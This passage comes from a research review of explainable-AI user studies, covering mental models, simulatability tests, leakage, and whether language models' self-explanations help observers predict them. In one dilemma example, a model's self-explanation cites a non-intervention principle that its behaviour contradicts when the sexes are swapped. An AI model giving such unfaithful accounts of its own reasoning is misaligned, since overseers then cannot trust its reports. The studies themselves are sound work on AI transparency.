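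The analysis covered 110 people. Those who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they trusted the system too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but later underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Their first impression outweighed the more recent evidence of its strengths.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that people who saw the system's strengths first formed a better mental model of what it did well. A generally favourable opinion of the system could produce the same result. Such an opinion should also have led these people to overrate the system's weak points more than the other group did, but the researchers found no significant difference there. They suspect that many participants never noticed some of the weaknesses, because they had little reason to watch the videos the system had wrongly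 left out of its search results.

Explanations did not significantly reduce the effect of order. They also did not help participants predict whether the system would match particular video frames to a search. Participants predicted correctly about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

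People may also explain away evidence that contradicts their mental model. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted whether office workers were available. Users who saw evidence against their idea of how it worked often tried to fit the evidence into that idea. Kulesza and colleagues infer that people need help forming a correct picture as early as possible.

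Another approach is to address the mistaken belief directly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 628 people, most of whom received AI advice on which exercise to recommend. For one group, the system predicted what a typical person would choose and explained why its own choice was better. These people gained more decision-making skill than those who read only the reasons for the AI's choice.

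The benefit may depend on guessing the misconception correctly. People learned less when the explanation contrasted the AI's choice with a random alternative, though the difference was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues tested only short-term gains in task knowledge. To correct a user's mental model of an AI, an explanation would instead have to contrast the system's rule with the one the user imagines. For example, a user who thinks the postcode lender refuses people with past defaults would need to read that a default makes no difference.

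### Letting people choose their questions

A system can't always detect what someone has misunderstood, but it can let them ask questions. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a question-and-answer format with a written report for teaching participants how a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made predictions without help. In the learning phase, they made a prediction about a person, saw the model's output and the explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they returned to the initial cases and predicted the model's output, again without help.

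One group got all the explanations at once in a report. The other could click on questions in a chat window, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and read the answers there. Both groups had access to the same explanations, but the group that chose its questions predicted the model's outputs significantly better in the final test (*p* = 0.004). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or in how well they predicted its outputs during the learning phase.

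The people who improved most tended to ask first which attributes were most important, and then what would happen if particular ones changed. Those who improved least were more likely to start with questions about single attributes and to stop sooner. Getting an overview first may help, or more motivated people may just ask more questions. Participants didn't seem to know what helped them. Both groups gave their lowest usefulness ratings to explanations of what would happen if one attribute changed, although the people who improved most used them much more.

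This experiment is especially relevant because its final test measured system knowledge with the explanations removed. A serious weakness is that the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final predictions with an attribute that the explanations had consistently shown to be irrelevant. These people may have been inattentive, but they may also have failed to learn from the explanations. If this happened more often with one explanation format, excluding them could have distorted the comparison.

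The conditions were also favourable to learning. In a pilot with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues used medical data and randomly selected test cases during the learning phase. Students struggled to remember numerical thresholds and to apply what they had learned to very different cases. The researchers therefore switched to more familiar, mostly categorical data and to test cases that closely resembled those participants had just studied.

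### Transcriptions and marked errors

The type of explanation can matter as much as the format. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people used a system that translated French speech into English text. For each of 16 passages, they decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. Another AI system then used the resulting passage to answer a question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each sentence sent to the translator. Participants lost six points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. To score well, they had to recognise where the translation was likely to contain errors that would affect the answer.

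One group had no extra help. Another saw the translation system's own transcription of the French speech. For the third group, a separate model highlighted likely errors in the English text.

| Help | Score, basic French | Score, intermediate French | Score, fluent French | Score, everyone | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.60 | 30.00 | 71.00 | 46.87 | 64.58% |
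| Transcription | 34.00 | 56.67 | 54.20 | 49.80 | 67.99% |
| Marked errors | 41.75 | 34.14 | 43.00 | 38.53 | 70.00% |

Highlighting errors led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores. Participants often sent every highlighted sentence to the translator, including those with harmless errors. The highlighting helped them find errors, so they had less need to learn when the system fails. A transcription requires more thought. If it contains the wrong French word, a reader who knows some French can see that the system misrecognized the speech, and may expect the same problem with similar sounds.

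This would explain why transcriptions helped people with intermediate French most. People with basic French may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Fluent speakers did worse with transcriptions than without, and Han and colleagues suggest that they read the text instead of listening carefully. However, each combination of language level and help had only four to seven people. The researchers tested the differences between types of help only among intermediate speakers, who scored significantly better with transcriptions than with no help. The help also stayed on screen throughout, so a higher score doesn't prove that people had a better mental model they could use without it.

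People with intermediate or fluent French improved as they went along in all three groups, so explanations weren't the only source of learning. They learned to respond to incomplete or unnatural sentences. The system did worse on sport than on science, but people had trouble using the topic as a clue.

### Where learning has succeeded

Attention has the best-supported remedy, which is to give people a task they can't complete without the explanation. The evidence for the other steps is narrower. People usually interpret a simple chart correctly if they stick to what it shows. They can generalise when new cases resemble the ones they studied, or when the system follows a concept they already have. They can give up a mistaken belief if the explanation addresses it, but Buçinca and colleagues showed this only for beliefs about the task.

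It is harder to show that explanations improve people's knowledge of the system. Nourani and colleagues compared people who had seen explanations with people who hadn't, and found no difference in how well they predicted the system's behavior. Mindlin and colleagues found that letting people choose their questions improved their knowledge, but both groups received explanations and saw the model's outputs, so participants might have learned just as much from the outputs alone. Kulesza and colleagues had earlier found that people could grasp many details of how a recommender worked, but a human teacher had taught them.

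## Testing whether people can predict the system

To test whether a system's explanations teach people more than its outputs alone would, researchers can ask people to predict outputs they haven't seen and compare those who received explanations with those who didn't. Researchers call this kind of prediction task forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described it as giving a person an input and an explanation and having them work out the system's output, "regardless of the true output".

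### How a forward simulation test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether explanations teach people the imaginary lender's points system. The test could run as follows:

1. **Training cases.** The researcher divides participants into two groups at random. Both groups study the same 16 applications and see what the lender decided. One group also reads an explanation of each decision.
2. **Removal.** The researcher takes the explanations away.
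3. **Test cases.** Both groups see 20 new applications with the decisions hidden, and predict each decision.
4. **Scoring.** The researcher counts how many predictions match the lender's decisions. Whether the applicants later repaid doesn't matter.

The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy between the groups:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

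If the group with explanations correctly predicts 75% of the decisions and the comparison group 60%, the gain is 15 percentage points. The 75% would be hard to interpret without the comparison group, because people can learn a lot just from seeing decisions.

A good judge of borrowers could predict most of an accurate lending system's decisions without understanding how the system works. Researchers therefore often choose test cases so that the system is right in only half of them. A person who always gives the true answer then scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses between two options.

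### When the explanation gives away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the test, people can see the explanation while they predict, which can make the task trivial. For the applicant who earns €3,100, has two late payments and owes €5,000, a feature attribution would show that, compared with the average applicant, income lowered the score by one point and late payments by six, while debt made no difference. Anyone who knows that the average score is 25 and the pass mark is 20 can subtract seven and predict a refusal, without knowing how many points the system deducts for each late payment. A counterfactual statement is even easier to use, because "With a monthly income of €3,300, this applicant would have received the loan" implies that the loan was refused.

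This flaw is called leakage. Suppose people predict 12 of the 20 decisions correctly without explanations and all 20 with the attributions on the screen, a simulatability gain of 40 percentage points. If the same people go back to 12 once the attributions disappear, the gain is zero, and the 40 points showed only that they could get each decision from the attributions by subtraction.

Common explanation methods have this problem. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME explanations include a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. To correct for this, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure for explanations in words that controls for how much the explanation gives away the output. Explanations in words now include language models' accounts of their own answers, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations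 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines.

The other response to leakage is to remove the explanation before the test, and only this tests learning. Even without leakage, people who predict well with an explanation on the screen may be unable to do so a minute after it disappears. A test with the explanation visible still measures whether people can apply it, which may be enough for an auditor who will always have explanations at hand.

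Removing the explanation doesn't prevent every shortcut. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with simulator models, which are language models that take the place of human participants. The simulators studied a classifier's outputs with explanations, and then predicted its outputs for new texts without explanations, such as whether it would label someone a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. On several datasets, simulators that had seen no examples or explanations still scored above 70%, although the classifier was wrong in half the test cases. They classified the texts themselves, and must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

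To prevent this, researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only revealed the hidden name, for instance by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It outperformed every genuine explanation they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier decided. The simulators were language models, but a human participant could use the same hint.

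### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a system that answered questions about pictures. They recruited 280 online workers, who gave 28,000 responses. Each worker saw 100 pictures with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The first 50 pictures were for training and the rest were for the test. Some workers predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

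After each training prediction, some workers found out what the system had done. Some also saw an explanation, either a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer or a chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves.

Feedback raised accuracy from about 63% to 76% for predicting whether the system would be right, and from 21% to 51% for predicting its exact answer. People discovered, for instance, that the system often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Explanations made no significant difference, whether people saw them throughout, only during the test or only during training. In the training-only condition, the one that tests learning, people with feedback and explanations did no better than people with feedback alone. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy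 to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

Hase and Bansal tested a wider range of explanations on two systems. One used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified film reviews as positive or negative. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests, which produced 2,166 responses.

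In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the system's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. They couldn't look at the 16 cases or the explanations while predicting. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the system's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation, and then with the explanation of the original case on the screen. In both tests, the researchers balanced the cases so that guessing the true answer wouldn't help.

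The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received explanations. The first two results columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal details | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly always gives the same output) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
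| Prototype (a similar example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary (steps that would change the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and neither is clear evidence of learning. Students could see the prototype explanations during the counterfactual test, and Hase and Bansal suspect that these explanations help only when people see them alongside the case. The LIME result combines the forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward test, when students no longer had the explanations, no method produced a significant gain. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Some students also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 cases.

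Another difficulty is that some of the improvement could have come from practice. Everyone went through the two rounds in the same order, with the same 16 cases and the same questions, and no group did both rounds without explanations.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raised this objection and assigned different people to each condition. Their 1,150 online participants learned to predict image classifiers in three short sessions, each with five training pictures and seven test pictures. Some saw no explanations, while others saw one of six kinds of heat map showing which parts of the training pictures had influenced the classifier. A control group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier, in case having something extra to look at made people pay more attention.

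The researchers removed the explanations for the test but let participants look back at a "reservoir" of earlier material, so participants had less to remember. The experiment therefore tested their ability to apply what they had seen to new pictures more than their memory of it.

Colin and colleagues measured the benefit as a ratio. After *K* training cases:

Utility-*K* = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

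A score of 1 means explanations made no difference. A ratio depends on the starting point, so a rise from 50% to 60% gives 1.2 and a rise from 80% to 90% gives 1.125, although the simulatability gain is 10 percentage points in both cases. The overall Utility score combines the results of the three sessions.

| Classifier's task | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, irrelevant heat map | Accuracy, best explanation | Utility of best explanation |
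|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 1.00 |

The accuracies are averages over the three sessions. Three of the six kinds of heat map helped significantly with the dogs and wolves, and three with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Irrelevant heat maps made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy, so extra attention can't explain the successes.

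The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A heat map that highlights the snow makes this fairly obvious, and everyone knows what snow is. Popowski and colleagues later found that people could predict ranking algorithms when the algorithm followed a concept they knew. With the foxes, a heat map might highlight the ears, but both species have ears, and the map doesn't show which feature of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues think this is why the explanations failed. Their evidence is that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but they compared only three tasks, so they can't rule out other causes.

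These mixed results are typical. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a system better, but had mixed effects on objective measures such as forward simulation.

### Explanations that highlight the wrong place

Colin and colleagues also compared their results with a computer-calculated measure of faithfulness, and found that more faithful heat maps weren't generally more useful. But the heat maps differed in other ways, such as how complicated they looked. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of correctness in an experiment with 200 people. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

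Participants predicted how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve contained a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, hidden among random ups and downs of a similar size. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that the AI's decision depended on. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Each participant made 20 training predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it.

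The heat map stayed visible during the test. It showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley, so it didn't give away the answer.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People were significantly less accurate with heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret the small difference between the two lowest groups as a sign that correctness stops mattering below some threshold. However, people would have scored 50% by guessing, so accuracy could not have fallen much below its level with the 70% correct heat maps.

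Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heat maps, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the test cases, while many of the others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks and valleys when the researchers asked what the AI looked for. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, and others may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without realising that the AI used it to decide.

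Every group had explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. It also doesn't test what people could do afterwards. Even someone who knew the rule would have struggled to tell the relevant peak from the random ones without the heat map.

### Counterfactual explanations with ranges

A counterfactual explanation usually gives a single alternative, such as the exact living area at which an AI would have valued a house €50,000 lower. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values. Ranges might tell people more about the system because they cover many cases. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 236 people, who received no explanations, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or intervals.

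In the first 20 trials, participants saw the details of a house, the AI's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues describe this as better understanding of the model and conclude that intervals are superior, but the interval group didn't differ significantly from the groups with other explanations. The task also didn't require understanding the model, because people could get closer to the true price by moving their estimate towards the AI's. The interval group may have been more willing to do so, since they also chose to rely on the AI more often in a later part of the experiment when they had full information about the house.

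The next 20 trials were a better test of what participants knew about the system. Participants saw the details of a house and estimated both its true price and the price the AI would give, before seeing the AI's answer and the explanation. No group did significantly better than another on either estimate, so the benefit of intervals appeared only while people could see them.

### Remembering rules and weights

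An explanation that is easy to use may be hard to remember. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared general explanations of an AI's decisions. One group saw rules in the form of small decision trees. Another saw weights, which people could multiply by each attribute and add up, much like the lender's points. A third group saw a mixture of the two. The 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Each person made some predictions with the explanation visible and others with it hidden, and saw the AI's answer after each one.

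When people could see the rules, their accuracy was 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. It fell to 63.9% for both when the rules were hidden. Visible weights led to lower accuracy for mushrooms (65.6%) than visible rules, but hiding the weights caused no significant drop for either product. For wine, people who had to rely on memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules. A researcher who tested people only with the explanations on the screen would have chosen rules for mushrooms and missed that most of the rules' advantage disappeared when they were hidden.

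To explain the difference, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of how people reason with these explanations. It stores each weight, threshold or branch as a separate memory. The strength of a memory is

*A* = ln(Σ Δ*t*<sup>−0.5</sup>) − *m* + *ε*

where each Δ*t* is the time since the person last used the memory, the time since the use before that, and so on. The number *m* counts mismatches between the memory and what the person is trying to recall, and *ε* is random noise. The person remembers the item only if *A* exceeds a threshold. Suppose someone used a fact 4 and 16 seconds ago. Ignoring mismatches and noise, its strength is ln(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.29. If the person doesn't use it for another 100 seconds, its strength falls to about −1.66.

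To follow a decision tree from memory, a person has to recall an attribute, its threshold and the next branch, and then do the same at the next level. One mistake can send them down the wrong path. In preliminary interviews, one student had compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. With weights, it may be enough to remember roughly which attributes count for or against an outcome. CoXAM can use this shortcut or attempt the arithmetic. It chooses between strategies by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time needed:

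value of a strategy = chance of being right − *γ* × expected time

A larger *γ* represents someone who is less willing to spend time on the problem.

After the researchers adjusted CoXAM to each participant's answers, its accuracy closely matched people's across the 12 combinations of product, explanation and visibility (*r* = 0.91). This shows that memory limits could produce these results, but it doesn't show that CoXAM could predict how new people would respond to a new explanation.

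The experiment is also limited as a test of learning. Everyone saw explanations, so there is no baseline for calculating a simulatability gain, and people could have learned partly from the feedback. The trials with hidden explanations took place in the same session as those with visible ones, so they tested memory only over a short time.

### Whether good predictions lead to good decisions

Most people use an AI to make decisions, not to predict its outputs. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether results from prediction tasks carry over to decision tasks. They showed people photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients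 the AI had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. In the other, 102 people made their own decision about the meal. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, while the rest had no AI or no explanations. The explanations were visible during both tasks, so neither experiment tested whether people had learned anything lasting about the AI.

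| Measure | Similar meals | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the prediction task, neither explanation was clearly better. In the decision task, however, people were much better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Most people who predicted the AI preferred seeing similar meals, but most who made their own decisions preferred lists of ingredients, even though the lists made them worse at noticing errors.

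Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People who have to predict an AI must study its explanation, but people choosing a meal can accept the recommendation without doing so. In a small follow-up, 11 people made decisions while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those of people who had predicted the AI. Talking about their reasoning may have made them examine the explanations more closely.

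Participants predicted the AI's decisions poorly. The true fat content was on the screen, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted about 75% of its decisions correctly. Participants predicted 64% correctly, and only about 40% when the explanations contained errors. A task in which people predicted the AI better might have revealed a difference between the explanations.

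Baer and colleagues acknowledge that success at predicting an AI doesn't necessarily carry over to working with it, but they defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement. They argue that explanations that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, where prior knowledge is no help, are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. *CoAX* (2026), which presents a related model of how people reason with feature attributions, also treats understanding an AI's predictions as "a necessary prerequisite to effective human-AI teaming".

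Buçinca and colleagues' results are compatible with this defence. They show that people can predict an AI equally well but make better or worse decisions with it, so prediction isn't enough for good decisions, though it could still be necessary. The house-price experiment challenges the defence more, because intervals improved people's price estimates without making them better at predicting the AI. That improvement disappeared when people had to estimate prices without the AI's help. Apparently, people can benefit from an explanation while they have it in front of them without learning how the system behaves. They need to predict the system more when they have to act before it does. For example, a loan officer choosing which applications to leave to the system has to anticipate its mistakes before it has made any decisions to explain.

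## What-if tests of language models' self-explanations

If the loan officer's system is a language model, the officer can ask it why it refused the last applicant and use the reply to guess how it will treat the next one. Researchers use counterfactual simulation to test whether such self-explanations improve people's guesses. Hase and Bansal's students took this kind of test when they predicted a system's output for an altered case.

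### One question and its variant

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to explanations that language models write freely in their own words. One of their examples is about a BLT, a sandwich of bacon, lettuce and tomato. The first four steps are theirs, and later researchers added the fifth:

1. The researchers ask GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answers yes, and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
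2. A language model generates a related question: is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?
3. An observer who has read the first question, the answer and the explanation predicts GPT-4's answer to the new question. Pork belly is pork, so the observer predicts yes.
4. The researchers put the new question to GPT-4. It answers no, so the prediction was wrong.
5. Another observer makes the same prediction without seeing the explanation, and the researchers compare the two.

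The second observer might suppose that cafés in Casablanca don't serve American sandwiches, predict that the model will say pork belly is easy to find, and be right. The explanation would have made the prediction worse, even though its claim about Morocco and bacon was true. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of observer over many questions. Leakage is less of a problem than in forward simulation, because the explanation is about a different question from the one the observer has to answer.

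Chen and colleagues measured what they called precision, which is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers. They counted only the variants to which the explanation implies an answer. For example, "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so they would drop that variant. They also measured generality, or how varied the remaining questions are:

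generality = 1 − average similarity between two variants

An explanation about all humans and meat applies to a wider range of questions than one about Muslims and pork. More general explanations were no more or less precise than narrower ones.

For yes/no questions that require several facts, crowdworkers' predictions had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Without the fifth step, it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to this precision. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, so the content of the explanations did matter.

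People's ratings of an explanation's factual correctness and coherence had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (about 0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict what the model will do.

### How much simulator models gain

Testing each explanation takes several predictions, which makes human observers expensive, so most later experiments use simulator models instead. The largest of these, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements in seven domains: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

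Each changed question was close to the original, usually another real record that differed in one or two features. In one pair, two patients' heart-disease profiles differed only in age, and the model gave different answers. A good explanation of the first answer would have mentioned age. Five simulator models made predictions for 7,000 such pairs, with and without the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible, as Gajos and Mamykina did when people's scores improved:

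normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

With GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 27.5 points, so the normalised gain was 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%, meaning the explanations removed about a third of the errors. The formula can exaggerate harm when accuracy starts high. For example, a fall from 90% to 70% gives a normalised gain of −200%.

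Self-explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11% to 36.5% after normalising. They varied more between topics, from a normalised gain of 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. With Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse (−30%).

GPT-5.2 also gave a misleading explanation in one dilemma. It chose to drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although all five simulators had predicted that it would drive straight on. Across the models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, all five simulators predicted wrongly for between 6% and 15% of explanations. Some of the other errors were unavoidable, because a model can answer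 the same question differently on different attempts. Even a simulator that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78% for that model.

The gain also depends on the simulator. The two strongest simulators gained about 5 points and the other three 11 to 12, mainly because the strongest already predicted 78% to 79% of answers correctly without explanations. The weaker ones tended to predict changes that didn't happen. As a simulator, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20%. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a simulator bias that a human observer might not have.

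*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports much larger gains with yes/no questions like those Chen and colleagues used, of about 30 points for a weaker simulator (GPT-3.5) and 15 for a stronger one (GPT-4.1). However, these simulators could decline to predict, which the researchers counted as an error. In one condition, GPT-3.5 made a prediction for 57% of questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, the overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

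### Whether the model's own account is what helps

A sensible text about heart disease might help an observer predict any competent model's answers, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing self-explanations with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations did better for all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other families provided roughly 90% of the benefit. The models may weigh the same features in similar ways, so that an explanation from one is largely true of another, or any reasonable argument for the original answer may help an observer.

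*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions rewritten as sentences. Three fairly small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages or reported that the passage contained no answer. The attribution method altered parts of the passage and measured how the model's answer changed. A template then turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential sentence. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, saw the passage and predicted each model's exact answer to another question about it. The researchers used 1,204 pairs of questions.

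| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

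A single word gave the simulator too little context, and rewording an attribution more fluently did not make it more useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the information in it was about the passage. Reading a Llama model's reasoning improved the simulator's predictions of that model by 24 points, and still improved its predictions of the other two by 18 points on average. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would find no answer to a question about when the Eastern office was founded. A careful reader could have noticed the missing office from the passage alone. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

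The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may apply only to questions about a passage. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and a justification written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for users were more helpful than the reasoning.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

People may most want an explanation when a model does something strange. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected such cases, mainly from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

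For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the inputs as a minimum and maximum for the result.

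Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether particular edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. The simulators did no better with the self-explanations than with the conversation alone.

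The researchers then used tens of thousands of the investigator's reports to train the models to name a cause and the edits that demonstrated it. The new explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues say the trained models gave confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The stronger simulators already did well from the conversation alone, so they had more correct judgements that a wrong prediction could overturn.

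Another result from this work weakens the case for privileged self-knowledge. The researchers trained two models to answer yes/no questions about how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved. But when each model learned from the same records of the other model's behaviour, it predicted that model just as well. This shows that a model can learn to predict behaviour without any special access to its cause. The result doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared explanations instead of trained predictions.

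### Why the results disagree

| Source | What the model did | What the simulator saw without an explanation | Gain from untrained self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Judged short profiles and moral dilemmas | The original question and answer | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Answered yes/no knowledge questions | The original question and answer | About 15 or 30 points, with declined predictions counted as errors |
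| Hong and Roth | Answered questions about a passage | The passage, original question and answer | 2.8 to 24.0 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Behaved unexpectedly in open-ended conversations | The whole conversation, including the response | None |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ, which is plausible. A patient's profile has a limited number of named features, and the changed question alters one or two of them, so an explanation that says which features mattered is likely to be relevant. In a long conversation, the cause may be something that nobody would think to mention, such as the name of an input. The investigator also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, which probably favours cases that the model's own account gets wrong. The edits that made no difference were also hard to dismiss, since the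 investigator had chosen to test them because they looked promising.

The baselines also differ. Without an explanation, the simulator saw only the model's answer in the profile test, but it saw the full response in the conversation test. The full response may already contain much of the reasoning, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Gemma, for instance, correctly worked through each step of the randomNum calculation before giving the wrong range.

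Finally, simulators in the conversation test judged *whether* the behaviour would change, while those in the profile test predicted the *new answer*. These are different abilities, as the example of the user with the false belief about the postcode lender showed.

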